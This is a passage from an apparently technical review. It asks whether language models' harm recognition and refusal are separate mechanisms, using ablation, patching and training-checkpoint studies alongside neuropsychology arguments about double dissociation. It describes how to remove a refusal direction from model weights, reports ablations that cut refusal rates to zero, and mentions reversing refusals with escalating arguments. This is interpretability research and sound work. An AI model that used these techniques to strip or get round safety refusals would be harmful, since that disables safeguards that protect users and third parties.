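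An alternative is to measure how much noise a probe can tolerate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, added increasing random noise to activations until a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The best probe accuracy was 74% or 75% after fine-tuning on each of three kinds of text, but the probes differed in robustness. The average noise level needed to bring accuracy below 60% was 5.63 after training on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and 6.94 and 7.38 after training on the other two kinds.

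Measuring noise tolerance before and after an ablation could reveal a weakened harm signal that probe accuracy doesn't show. The noise has to be scaled to the size of the activations, because a fixed amount disturbs large activations less. Reblitz-Richardson found that this effect accounted for most of an apparent difference between early and late layers. Like probe accuracy, noise tolerance doesn't show that the model uses the information.

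Refusal tends to change abruptly as requests become more harmful. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests at five levels of harm, each in three phrasings. The refusal rate was 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for those one level higher. Depending on the model, only 18 to 75 of the 300 requests drew a mix of compliance and refusal. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but this is weaker evidence of a sharp transition because a request in three phrasings can normally have only a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

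With such a sharp transition, a small loss of signal could turn many refusals into compliance if the requests were close to the threshold. If they were far above it, even a large loss might change nothing, and refusal would seem intact. Reblitz-Richardson hit this kind of ceiling when patching Llama on requests that it refused 83% to 100% of the time. The patches shifted moral judgment consistently but changed the refusal signal in inconsistent directions. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the refusal signal had no room to move, although the result could have looked like a dissociation.

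### Measuring sensitivity instead of accuracy

Accuracy and refusal rates mix two things: how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and how readily it gives a particular response. Signal detection theory, developed to study human perception, separates them. For refusal, a hit is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, are

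d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a weaker tendency to refuse. The invented results below show two ways an ablation could lower refusals of harmful requests from 84% to 50%.

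| Condition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Ablation raises the threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Ablation weakens the harm signal | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

The refusal rate for harmless requests distinguishes the two ablations, but the rate for harmful requests doesn't. The criterion, c, measures the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between harmful and harmless requests. In the last row, c rises only because the weaker signal moves the midpoint, while the threshold stays the same.

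*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied these measures to 13 models under eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The type of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of such variation in d′. All 13 models were more willing to refuse when the prompt emphasized refusing unsafe requests than when it emphasized answering. System prompts thus come closer than the tool setting discussed earlier to changing refusal without changing recognition.

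But Gupta and Tanwisuth computed d′ from refusals, so it measures only the discrimination that shows up in refusals. A model could recognize harm perfectly and still have a d′ near zero if it refused almost nothing. For an ablation study, researchers also need a d′ computed from the model's judgments of harm, where a hit is calling a harmful request harmful and a false alarm is calling a harmless one harmful. They can then compare each d′ with its own value before the ablation.

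Gondil's results show that one model can have higher sensitivity (d′) than another but lower accuracy. The models had to predict whether they would refuse each request. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29 but was right only 80.0% of the time, because it predicted refusal too often. GPT-5.2 had a d′ of 2.40 and was right 88.9% of the time. An ablation that corrected Llama's bias could raise its accuracy without improving its ability to tell the two outcomes apart.

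Sensitivity measures can still hit a ceiling. When a hit rate is 100% or a false-alarm rate is 0%, z is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of requests of each type. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, a perfect score then always gives a d′ of about 4.7, however far apart the model's internal signals are, so the test still needs requests that the model sometimes gets wrong.

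### Requests and ablations of different strengths

Reblitz-Richardson recommends a severity ladder, a series of similar requests that become gradually more harmful. One example goes from setting a monthly budget, to structuring cash deposits to avoid a reporting threshold, to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The most informative requests are those the model refuses, or judges harmful, about half the time, because the rate then has room to rise or fall.

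A ladder also lets researchers plot the response rate against the level of harm. According to *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), the slope of this curve corresponds to d′ and its crossing point to the criterion. An ablation that shifts the judgment curve sideways without flattening it has changed the model's threshold for judging a request harmful, but not how sharply it distinguishes levels of harm. The shift may look like a loss of recognition if all the test requests lie between the old and new crossing points.

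For some models, too few requests fall in the middle. For GPT-OSS, only 5.6% of the harmful requests did. Reblitz-Richardson first tried to reverse the model's firm refusals by inserting arguments, and failed in all seven attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still have been as high as 43%. The 6 reversals in 10 mentioned above came only when he later used a series of increasingly strong arguments. When researchers can't find intermediate requests, they can vary the strength of the intervention instead.

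It helps to test ablation and steering at several strengths. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reported similar effects for its directions partly because it compared them at a single, high steering strength. Over a wider range, directions related to safety and content policy took effect at low strengths, while the effects of those related to lack of capability or unclear requests grew more gradually. Partial ablation could also show which ability fails first. If refusal needs a stronger harm signal than judgment does, it should fail first, but in Llama a half-strength ablation lowered moral judgment while the refusal rate stayed the same.

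Researchers should also make the two tasks equally difficult at the start by choosing requests on which judgment and refusal have similar d′ values, both well away from the ceiling. Even then, the two curves may have different slopes, so the tasks may not need equally strong signals. A stronger test makes refusal the easier task by pairing refusals of blatantly harmful requests with judgments of subtly harmful ones.

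Suppose a model judges a request harmful when its harm signal exceeds 2 and refuses when the same signal exceeds 3. A blatant request scores 10 and a subtle one scores 4. If an ablation multiplies every signal by s, then as s falls, the model stops recognizing the subtle request as harmful at 0.5 but keeps refusing the blatant one until 0.3. No value of s makes the model answer the blatant request while still judging the subtle one harmful. If an ablation did produce that result, refusal's need for a stronger signal could explain it only if the ablation had weakened the signal much more for blatant requests than for subtle ones. Researchers could check this by measuring the harm signal for both kinds of request after the ablation.

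## Ablation and patching results on judgment and refusal in four models

Most of the ablation studies described so far measured refusal but not recognition. In the September 2026 study cited earlier, Reblitz-Richardson measured both refusal and moral judgment under the same interventions in four open chat models: OLMo-3-7B from Ai2, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. Most of the experiments use OLMo because Ai2 publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

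Moral judgment is related to harm recognition but is a different ability. The moral judgment test presents short scenarios with a fixed choice of answers and counts how often the model judges the conduct correctly. Lying in a job interview, for example, is wrong but involves no harmful request. A model could also recognize that a request for a toxin recipe is dangerous and still judge everyday conduct poorly. An ablation's effect on moral judgment therefore doesn't show whether it damaged harm recognition. In GPT-OSS, the internal signals for the two overlapped only in part, with the moral directions accounting for 0.18 of the harm direction, where 1 would mean all of it.

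### Removing the refusal direction from the weights

For each model, Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction r from mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The next step was to edit the weights of one layer so that it could no longer write anything along r. If the matrix W produces a block's output, the edited matrix is

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

If r = (1, 0), a block that would have added (3, 4) to the residual stream adds (0, 4) instead. The table shows the effects of this ablation on three of the models. The refusal rates are for harmful requests that were not used to find the direction, and the judgment scores are for 48 scenarios.

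| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Judgment before | Judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

OLMo stopped refusing altogether and judged two more scenarios correctly than before. On a second set of requests, including borderline ones, its refusal rate fell from 25% to zero while its judgment accuracy stayed near 75%, at 73%. OLMo's normal refusal rate varies with the requests and the prompt format, so each result has to be compared with its own baseline.

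OLMo lost refusal but kept moral judgment, which is a single dissociation. Its judgment score started well below 100%, so a ceiling effect can't have hidden a loss. But each of the 48 scenarios counts for two percentage points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed. One shared signal would also produce this result if refusal needed more of it than judgment did. Qwen showed a similar result. The model judged three fewer scenarios correctly, which was within the range for ablations of random directions.

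Removing the refusal direction from Llama cut its refusal rate by about half and reduced the number of scenarios it judged correctly from 36 to 29. The 95% interval for the drop in judgment accuracy is 6 to 25 percentage points. Removing random directions of matched size left accuracy at 74.7% on average, and removing a direction for the assistant's voice left it at 75%. The damage to judgment was therefore specific to the refusal direction.

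The ablation also left Llama's refusal partly working. Compliance with borderline requests rose from 70% to 95%, but the model still refused almost half of the plainly harmful ones. This could be because the ablation weakened a signal that plainly harmful requests activate far above the threshold for refusal.

At half strength, Llama's judgment accuracy had already dropped by 8.3 points (interval 2 to 17), while its refusal rate was still 90%. OLMo showed the opposite pattern, losing refusal but keeping judgment. Together, these results look like a double dissociation, but that interpretation requires assuming that the two models had the same architecture before the damage.

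The joint loss in Llama has at least three possible explanations. Refusal and judgment may share a mechanism, they may be separate mechanisms that use the same input, or the refusal direction may overlap with a direction that judgment needs, so removing it damages both.

In these models, a low cosine between the judgment and refusal directions gives little reason to infer separate mechanisms. Reblitz-Richardson also computed a judgment direction, from activations just before the model approves or disapproves of something. At the last token before the reply, its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.32 in Qwen, 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama. Llama's directions were the closest to a right angle, yet Llama was the only model whose judgment clearly suffered under ablation. The comparison isn't exact, because the cosines for Llama and OLMo come from a different layer than the ablation.

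Neither kind of dissociation could be shown in GPT-OSS, because no single direction removed its refusals cleanly. A direction from the end of the prompt stopped 4% of them, and one from the last token of the model's reasoning stopped none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar result in the larger GPT-OSS-120B, where the refusal direction separated the data best but was causally brittle.

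### Removing each direction from OLMo in turn

To show a double dissociation within one model, a researcher has to damage each ability separately and test both each time. Reblitz-Richardson ran this cross-ablation on OLMo. The intervention removed a direction from the residual stream at layer 16, at every token, without changing the weights. The tests were 100 harmful requests and 120 moral judgment questions.

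| Direction removed | Refusal | Judgment accuracy | Newly refused | Newly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74.2% | – | – |
| Judgment | 74% | 75.8% | 12 | 0 |
| Refusal | 78% | 75.0% | 33 | 17 |
| Assistant's voice | 63% | 72.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Random (five directions) | 62% each | 73.3% to 75.0% | 0 | 0 |

Removing the judgment direction did not impair OLMo's judgment. The model answered 91 of the 120 questions correctly, compared with 89 before. Either it does not need this direction to judge, or later layers recovered the verdict from other information. Because its judgment was not impaired, this result cannot show whether refusal would survive a loss of judgment.

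After the removal, OLMo refused 12 requests that it had previously answered and answered none that it had previously refused. Its refusal rate was 12 percentage points higher than after removing a random direction, with an interval from 6 to 19. Information about moral approval may feed into the decision to refuse, or the removed direction may lie close to the ones that control refusal, so that removing it makes OLMo refuse a few borderline requests. Reblitz-Richardson proposed checking whether the 12 requests were the ones nearest the refusal threshold, but did not run the check.

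Strangely, removing the refusal direction raised OLMo's refusal rate by 16 points, and half of its 100 responses switched between answering and refusing. It refused 33 of the 38 requests it had previously answered and 45 of the 62 it had refused, so it was more likely to refuse the requests it had previously answered. The 17 new "answers" were the redirects described earlier, which begin "Certainly, however". If these count as declining, the model declined 95 of the 100 requests. Judgment accuracy was almost the same as with random directions removed, and the interval for the difference ran from 1.8 points lower to 3.3 points higher.

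The last two rows show that removing a direction does not always change refusal. The random directions are a weak control, because two unrelated directions in OLMo's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so removing a random one changes most activations very little. The direction for the assistant's voice is a better control because it corresponds to something the model represents. Removing it changed only one decision.

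### Why removing the refusal direction can increase refusal

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) suggest in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* why removing a refusal direction might not turn refusal off. Ablation sets every request's score along the direction to zero. If harmless requests typically score well below zero, this pushes the model toward refusal.

The same idea could explain why the weight edit and the cross-ablation had opposite effects. The weight edit stops a layer from adding anything along r, while the cross-ablation erases the total that has built up by that layer. In the invented example below, the model refuses when the total is above −2.

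| Request | Total before the layer | Layer adds | Normal total | After the weight edit | After setting the total to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally refused | −4 | +3 | −1, refuses | −4, answers | 0, refuses |
| Normally answered | −4 | +1 | −3, answers | −4, answers | 0, refuses |

The weight edit makes the model answer both requests, and setting the total to zero makes it refuse both. This is only a possible explanation for OLMo. The two experiments also changed different layers, 19 for the weight edit and 16 for the cross-ablation, and that could matter too.

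Marshall and colleagues' corrected ablation offers a way to test it. Instead of setting the score to zero, it sets it to the average score of harmless requests:

h' = h − (h·r)r + (m·r)r

Here m is the mean activation on harmless requests. If r = (1, 0) and m·r = −4, the corrected version changes the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 4), while ordinary ablation changes it to (0, 4). Marshall and colleagues found that in one recurrent language model, ordinary ablation produced nonsense while the corrected version produced coherent replies. If the corrected version reduced OLMo's refusals at layer 16, the increase in refusals under cross-ablation would be an effect of setting the component along r to zero.

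The original ablation was also more extensive than either of these. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post on Arditi and colleagues' work, describes removing the direction at every token and every layer, so later layers cannot write it back. Two researchers who both report "ablating the refusal direction" may therefore have changed the model in different ways, with opposite effects on refusal.

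### What the cross-ablation shows about a double dissociation

Neither ability declined when the direction named after it was removed, so the table shows neither half of a double dissociation. The directions' names describe how Reblitz-Richardson found them, and the matching abilities may not depend on them at layer 16.

The results in the table meet half of Sternberg's criterion of separate modifiability, with moral judgment standing in for harm recognition. Two interventions changed refusal but left judgment accuracy about the same. The results don't show the reverse, a change in judgment without a change in refusal, because none of the ablations of OLMo lowered its judgment accuracy by more than a few questions.

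All 100 requests were harmful, so the refusal rates can't show whether OLMo's sensitivity to harm changed or only its threshold for refusing.

### Transferring moral content between requests

Reblitz-Richardson used patching to find out which information the two decisions depend on. The experiment used pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's funds honestly. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far a patch moved the scores along the refusal and judgment directions just before the reply.

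A full patch transfers everything that differs between the two activations. A restricted patch transfers only the part of the difference that lies within a chosen set of directions:

h' = h + P(h_twin − h)

The projection P keeps only the part within the set. The measure is the share of the full patch's effect that the restricted patch reproduces. In the first 23 pairs, for example, the full patch moved OLMo's refusal score by −0.0833 and a patch along the harm direction alone moved it by −0.0261, so the share is about 0.31.

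The sweep repeats this with larger and larger sets of moral directions, which Reblitz-Richardson derived from differences between moral and neutral text. The results below pool the first 23 pairs with 19 from a replication.

| Moral directions transferred | Share of the judgment effect | Share of the refusal effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
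| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

As more moral directions are transferred, the share of the judgment effect reproduced keeps rising, while the share of the refusal effect levels off after three directions. Transferring the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the refusal effect, about as much as all 16 moral directions. Random directions reproduced almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on a harm signal and uses little of the other moral information that judgment uses.

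The evidence that the two shares differ is weaker than it appears in the table. Reblitz-Richardson did not compute an interval for the gap at each step. The only interval available for the difference comes from a related comparison, which used three moral directions taken from three datasets. The estimated difference there was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. This includes zero, so there may be no difference. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to determine whether there is one. The 19 new pairs on their own showed a gap in the same direction but were too few to be conclusive.

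The harm direction reproduced only about a third of the refusal effect, so the claim that refusal depends on harm also needs qualifying. The other two-thirds comes from other differences between the paired requests. Some of it may be harm that a single average direction misses, since different kinds of harm have somewhat different directions. Wording may also contribute, because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart can't be worded identically.

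### Could one signal explain the sweep?

Reblitz-Richardson found a simple formula that fits the sweep closely. The share for refusal is about equal to the share for judgment, up to a ceiling of 0.25:

refusal share ≈ min(0.25, judgment share)

In this formula, refusal never falls when judgment rises. A single shared resource can produce this pattern, as in the examples of the previous section, so the leveling-off is not enough to show that the two decisions use different information.

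A stronger test would transfer everything except the 16 moral directions. In the first 23 pairs, transferring the three dataset directions reproduced 0.34 of the refusal effect, and transferring everything else reproduced 0.76. The shares sum to roughly 1, so the effects are close to additive. If the same holds for the 16 directions and for judgment, the shares should be about as follows.

| Content transferred | Share of the judgment effect | Share of the refusal effect |
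|---|---|---|
| The 16 moral directions | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Everything else | 0.34 (inferred) | 0.76 (inferred) |

This would be a crossover, in which the moral directions affect judgment more than the remaining content does, and the remaining content affects refusal more. A single signal could not produce this pattern if more of it always increased both effects. But Reblitz-Richardson does not report how much of the judgment effect the remaining content reproduces, and the uncertainty about the gap also applies to the inferred numbers. Measuring the missing value would take one more set of patches on the same pairs.

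Even a clear crossover would separate refusal from moral judgment, not from harm recognition. The patching results suggest that refusal depends on harm recognition. Changing the harm signal alone changed the refusal score, as expected if recognition comes first and refusal follows. But this score is internal, and the effect could not be confirmed in the model's behavior because OLMo refused no more than about 17% of requests at any level of harmful intent.

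### Different patching results in the other models

In Llama, refusal used as much of the moral content as judgment did. The moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgment effect, and the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the refusal effect. Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether the moral directions driving Llama's refusal represented only several kinds of harm. Four harm directions captured 0.21 of these moral directions, slightly less than the 0.24 captured by four directions for positive and negative sentiment.

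These figures come from layer 12, while the OLMo sweep used layer 16. Patches that removed harmful content from Llama's activations lowered its refusal score at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama has largely settled its decision by layer 16. But patches that added harmful content at that layer raised the refusal score, so the decision could still move toward refusal.

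The two models look less different when compared at the same depth. Reblitz-Richardson reports that at layer 12 the shares in OLMo were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10. At another layer they were 0.24 and 0.66, a gap of 0.42. Results from layer 12 alone would have made a much weaker case for separate inputs.

Llama's patching result may explain why ablation reduced both its refusal and its judgment. If Llama's refusal uses broad moral content, the refusal direction may carry some of that content, and removing the direction would then damage judgment too. OLMo's refusal uses less of this content, so removing its refusal direction would do little damage to its judgment. The ablation and patching results would then be consistent for each model. But Reblitz-Richardson proposed this explanation to account for the unexpected loss in Llama, so it still needs to be tested on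 a model whose ablation results are not yet known.

Qwen does not fully fit the explanation. Its moral directions reproduced 0.54 of the refusal effect, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone, so its refusal seems to use more than one harm signal. On this account, removing its refusal direction should have reduced its judgment somewhat. The observed loss was three scenarios out of 48, too small to confirm or rule out a real one. The gap of 0.12 between Qwen's judgment and refusal shares is also uncertain, since it is based on only 19 pairs (interval −0.04 to 0.25).

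There are no patching results of this kind for GPT-OSS. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm. These figures are correlational and do not show that refusal depends on the harm signal.

### When moral content and refusal form in training

If judgment and refusal develop at different times during training, they are less likely to be a single mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson therefore tracked the moral and refusal directions through OLMo's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant.

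The moral directions form early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the first stage of post-training, then rotated the directions by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them unchanged. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), an earlier study of base models, also found that directions for different moral concerns, such as care and fairness, form early in pretraining.

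Refusal has only a weak precursor in the base model. There, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine of 0.155 with the final refusal direction. That is about twice the 95th percentile for comparable random directions (0.070), so the similarity is probably not due to chance. The precursor settled into a stable form over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints, but it did not develop into the final refusal direction. Its cosine with that direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

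Evidence from other models supports the view that refusal develops late in training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. The base model rarely refused, and removing the difference between harmful and harmless requests had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, removing that difference reduced refusals, and the reduction was much larger after the later stages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that post-training moves the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and that the new direction depends on the training method.

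But comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the contrast. The first number covers changes only up to the end of pretraining, while the second compares the base model with the finished assistant. Between those two models, the moral directions have a cosine of about 0.76. The moral directions also come from sentences, averaged over all their tokens, while the refusal direction comes from requests, at a chat template token that a base model has had little or no training on. Activations at that token would probably change in post-training whatever they represented.

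It would be better to compare how harm recognition itself changes during training. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for seven kinds of harm through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. These directions also shifted most between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which refusal appears in OLMo-2-1B. Harm recognition may therefore also come partly from post-training.

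Maruyama and Pace steered the finished model with harm directions from late pretraining checkpoints, which changed its refusal rate modestly. Directions from after post-training had much larger effects. This suggests that part of the harm signal exists before the model learns to refuse, and that post-training makes refusal more sensitive to it.

Steering by adding the harm direction sometimes made the finished model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it reduced refusals only a little. Maruyama and Pace take this to mean that harmfulness is only one input to refusal. Half their test prompts were harmful and half harmless, and the unsteered model refused about 31% of them, so the refusal rate could rise further than it could fall. Even so, the small reduction agrees with the patching result that the harm direction accounts for about a third of the effect on OLMo's refusal score.

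Moral directions may form before a model uses them to judge. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) found that a probe could read the moral framing of an event from the base version of Gemma-3-4B, but that this information causally affected the model's judgment only after instruction tuning. There is weaker evidence of the same change in OLMo, where agreement between the model's internal moral representation and its stated judgments rose from 0.375 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.500 in the final model. Judgment and refusal may both become connected to older information during post-training, so their histories do not establish that one forms earlier than the other.

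Post-training can also affect how easily an ablation removes refusal. Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2-1B to refuse chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in each copy's training refusals from 1 to 16, and compared the copies at similar refusal rates. Removing a single direction prevented fewer refusals in the copies trained on more varied openings. Labunets's explanation is that repeated openings such as "I'm sorry" concentrate the training signal along a few directions.

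The wording of the training examples could therefore partly explain why one edit removed all of OLMo's refusals but only about half of Llama's. If so, the share of refusals that a single edit removes is a poor measure of how separate refusal is from judgment. To test the effect of wording, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on more or less varied refusals, then measure both refusal and judgment after the ablation. This would show whether the wording affects only how much refusal the ablation removes or also how much it damages judgment.

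## Whether separate effects of damage imply separate mechanisms

None of the ablations in the four models produced a double dissociation between moral judgment and refusal. Even if a later experiment produced one between harm recognition and refusal, a researcher would have to assume that damage leaves the remaining parts working as before (the locality assumption) to conclude that the mechanisms are separate. The researcher would also need some reason to think that the model has modules. Critics have attacked these two premises most often, first using small artificial networks and more recently using language models.

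### Farah's case against locality

In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) argued that the locality assumption is probably wrong as a general rule. If the parts of a system constantly exchange activity, damage to one may stop an intact part from behaving normally. Farah still thought that researchers could learn about the normal mind from patients, provided they worked out how damage affects an interactive system instead of assuming that it removes one part and leaves the rest unchanged.

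One of Farah's examples was knowledge of living things. Some patients lose this knowledge but still know about tools and furniture, and others show the reverse. Under the locality assumption, the obvious explanation is that the brain stores the two kinds of knowledge separately. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a network without that division. Its memory had 60 units for what things look like and 20 for what they do or are for. Students had marked up dictionary definitions and found 7.7 visual descriptions per functional one for living things, but only 1.4 for nonliving things. The network's patterns reflected this difference, with a living thing using 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units on average, and a nonliving thing 9.4 and 6.7.

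Damage to the visual units impaired the network's knowledge of living things more than its knowledge of nonliving things, while damage to the functional units impaired only its knowledge of nonliving things. The network had two separate parts, but they were divided by visual and functional information, so a researcher who inferred from the deficits that one part stored living things and the other nonliving things would have been wrong.

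The network also violated locality. Damaging only the visual units made the intact functional units produce worse patterns for living things. Each unit needed input from the others to reach its correct activation. Living things had so few functional units that these could not reach their correct activation once most of the visual units were gone.

In another example, some people who cannot recognize faces after brain damage still learn the correct name for a familiar face faster than a wrong one. Their recognition may be intact but cut off from awareness, or, as Farah suggested, a damaged recognition system may retain enough information to speed up learning but too little to produce a name. Similarly, a probe that still detects harm after an ablation may be reading the remains of a signal that the model can no longer use.

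The dispute was partly about what locality means. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned how Farah's models violated the assumption. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a reply, agreed that the assumption was doubtful but argued that one can reject it without holding that representations are spread over many units.

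Almost any ablation in a language model strictly violates locality, the assumption that the undamaged parts keep working as before, because every later layer computes with the altered residual stream. This is a problem only if the disturbance is large enough to change the conclusion.

### A double dissociation from shared parts

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a network that learned to read 40 words to study a contrast between two patients. One patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly.

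Bullinaria describes the design in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Thirty-two letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. The meaning units fed 61 units for speech sounds through another hidden layer. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units, and this exchange pulled a roughly correct pattern toward the exact meaning of a word. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words.

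Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but reading concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because their meanings are richer. Random damage at either place could produce either deficit, so the location only made one deficit more likely.

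The smallest example of this has two units. Unit a supplies 0.8 of what task 1 needs and 0.2 of what task 2 needs, and unit b does the reverse. A task succeeds if its total is above 0.5.

| Damage | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, succeeds | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, succeeds |
| Remove a | 0.2, fails | 0.8, succeeds |
| Remove b | 0.8, succeeds | 0.2, fails |

This is a perfect double dissociation, although both units serve both tasks. Chater gives an everyday example. One athlete gets blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Each can still do the other event because the two press on different parts of the hand, but both events use the whole arm.

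In Davies's example of two shared modules, completely removing either one would expose the overlap. In the present example it doesn't, because a task can succeed without one of its contributors. The overlap is visible only in the totals, where removing contributor a lowers task 2 from 1.0 to 0.8. A refusal rate can also hide such a change, so researchers should record how likely the model was to refuse each request as well.

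Another test is to damage both units together. If a researcher first weakens unit a to 60% of its strength, task 1 gets 0.48 from a and 0.2 from b, a total of 0.68, and succeeds. Removing b as well leaves 0.48, and task 1 fails. If the units were true modules, with a supplying all of task 1, the weakened a would supply 0.6 and removing b would make no difference. In a language model, a researcher could partly ablate the refusal direction and check whether ablating the harm direction now affects refusal more than it did before. Such an effect would not be surprising, though, because harm is probably an input to refusal. A more telling test would be to weaken harm recognition and check whether ablating the refusal direction then affects it.

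### What happened as the networks grew

In Plaut's network, the two damaged sites at least had different roles. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) looked for double dissociations in networks without this division of roles. A typical network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. It learned to copy its input, but to flip the last three bits when the first four were all ones or all zeros. This gave 224 patterns that followed the main rule and 32 that followed the sub-rule. Bullinaria and Chater then damaged the trained network in several ways and counted its errors.

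| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the sub-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink all weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows form a double dissociation, and each shows the effect of cutting a single connection. But those connections were not modules for the two rules. The network had only twice as many hidden units as it needed, so a few connections strongly influenced the output without having an identifiable function.

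In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater reported that in larger networks the double dissociations became single ones, in which damage always impaired the irregular patterns first. Bullinaria explains this by comparing each contribution to an output unit with the unit's total input. Suppose the total is 5. If it is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.05, losing one changes almost nothing. If it is the sum of 9, −6 and 2, losing the 9 leaves −4 and reverses the output. With enough hidden units, each contribution is small, so damage weakens all the patterns gradually, and those the network learned last and least securely fail first. Eliminating the artifactual double dissociations took tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

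Bullinaria later found an exception. A network with 100 hidden units learned 200 regular and 20 irregular patterns, with the irregular ones presented about 30 times as often. Regularity and frequency both protect a pattern from damage, but at different rates. By removing carefully chosen amounts of either hidden units or connections, Bullinaria obtained a crossover between the two sets of patterns. The crossover required a delicate balance, but Bullinaria notes that real languages have a similar one, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

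Selecting unusual cases of damage can also produce double dissociations that typical damage does not, as in Plunkett and Bandelow's thousands of damaged copies. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) found the same effect after applying 1,000 random lesions to each network. On average, the lesions produced a double dissociation between knowledge of living and nonliving things only in networks with modular structure. But selecting rare lesions produced one in the non-modular networks too.

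Language models are far larger than any of these networks, so random damage should rarely produce such artifacts. Roll and colleagues found that damage to a single layer caused language symptoms in models with about 1 billion parameters but none they could detect in a model with 7 billion. Studies of refusal, however, search for the component or direction with the largest effect rather than damaging parts at random. A successful search therefore finds the kind of influential part that misled researchers in small networks, so the model's size does little to prevent the same mistake.

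### Van Orden's objection to modularity

Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001) argue in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* that the way researchers choose cases makes double dissociations circular evidence for modules. The argument needs pure cases, meaning patients whose damage affects only one module. Researchers exclude other patients using criteria that come from a theory about which modules exist.

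Their main example is reading. Bullinaria describes one patient, KT, who read regular words and invented words perfectly but managed only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. From such cases, many psychologists inferred that reading uses one route for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules. Van Orden and colleagues argue that researchers have never agreed on fixed criteria for pure cases of these disorders. When a patient does not fit the proposed modules, a defender of modules can always exclude the patient or add another module.

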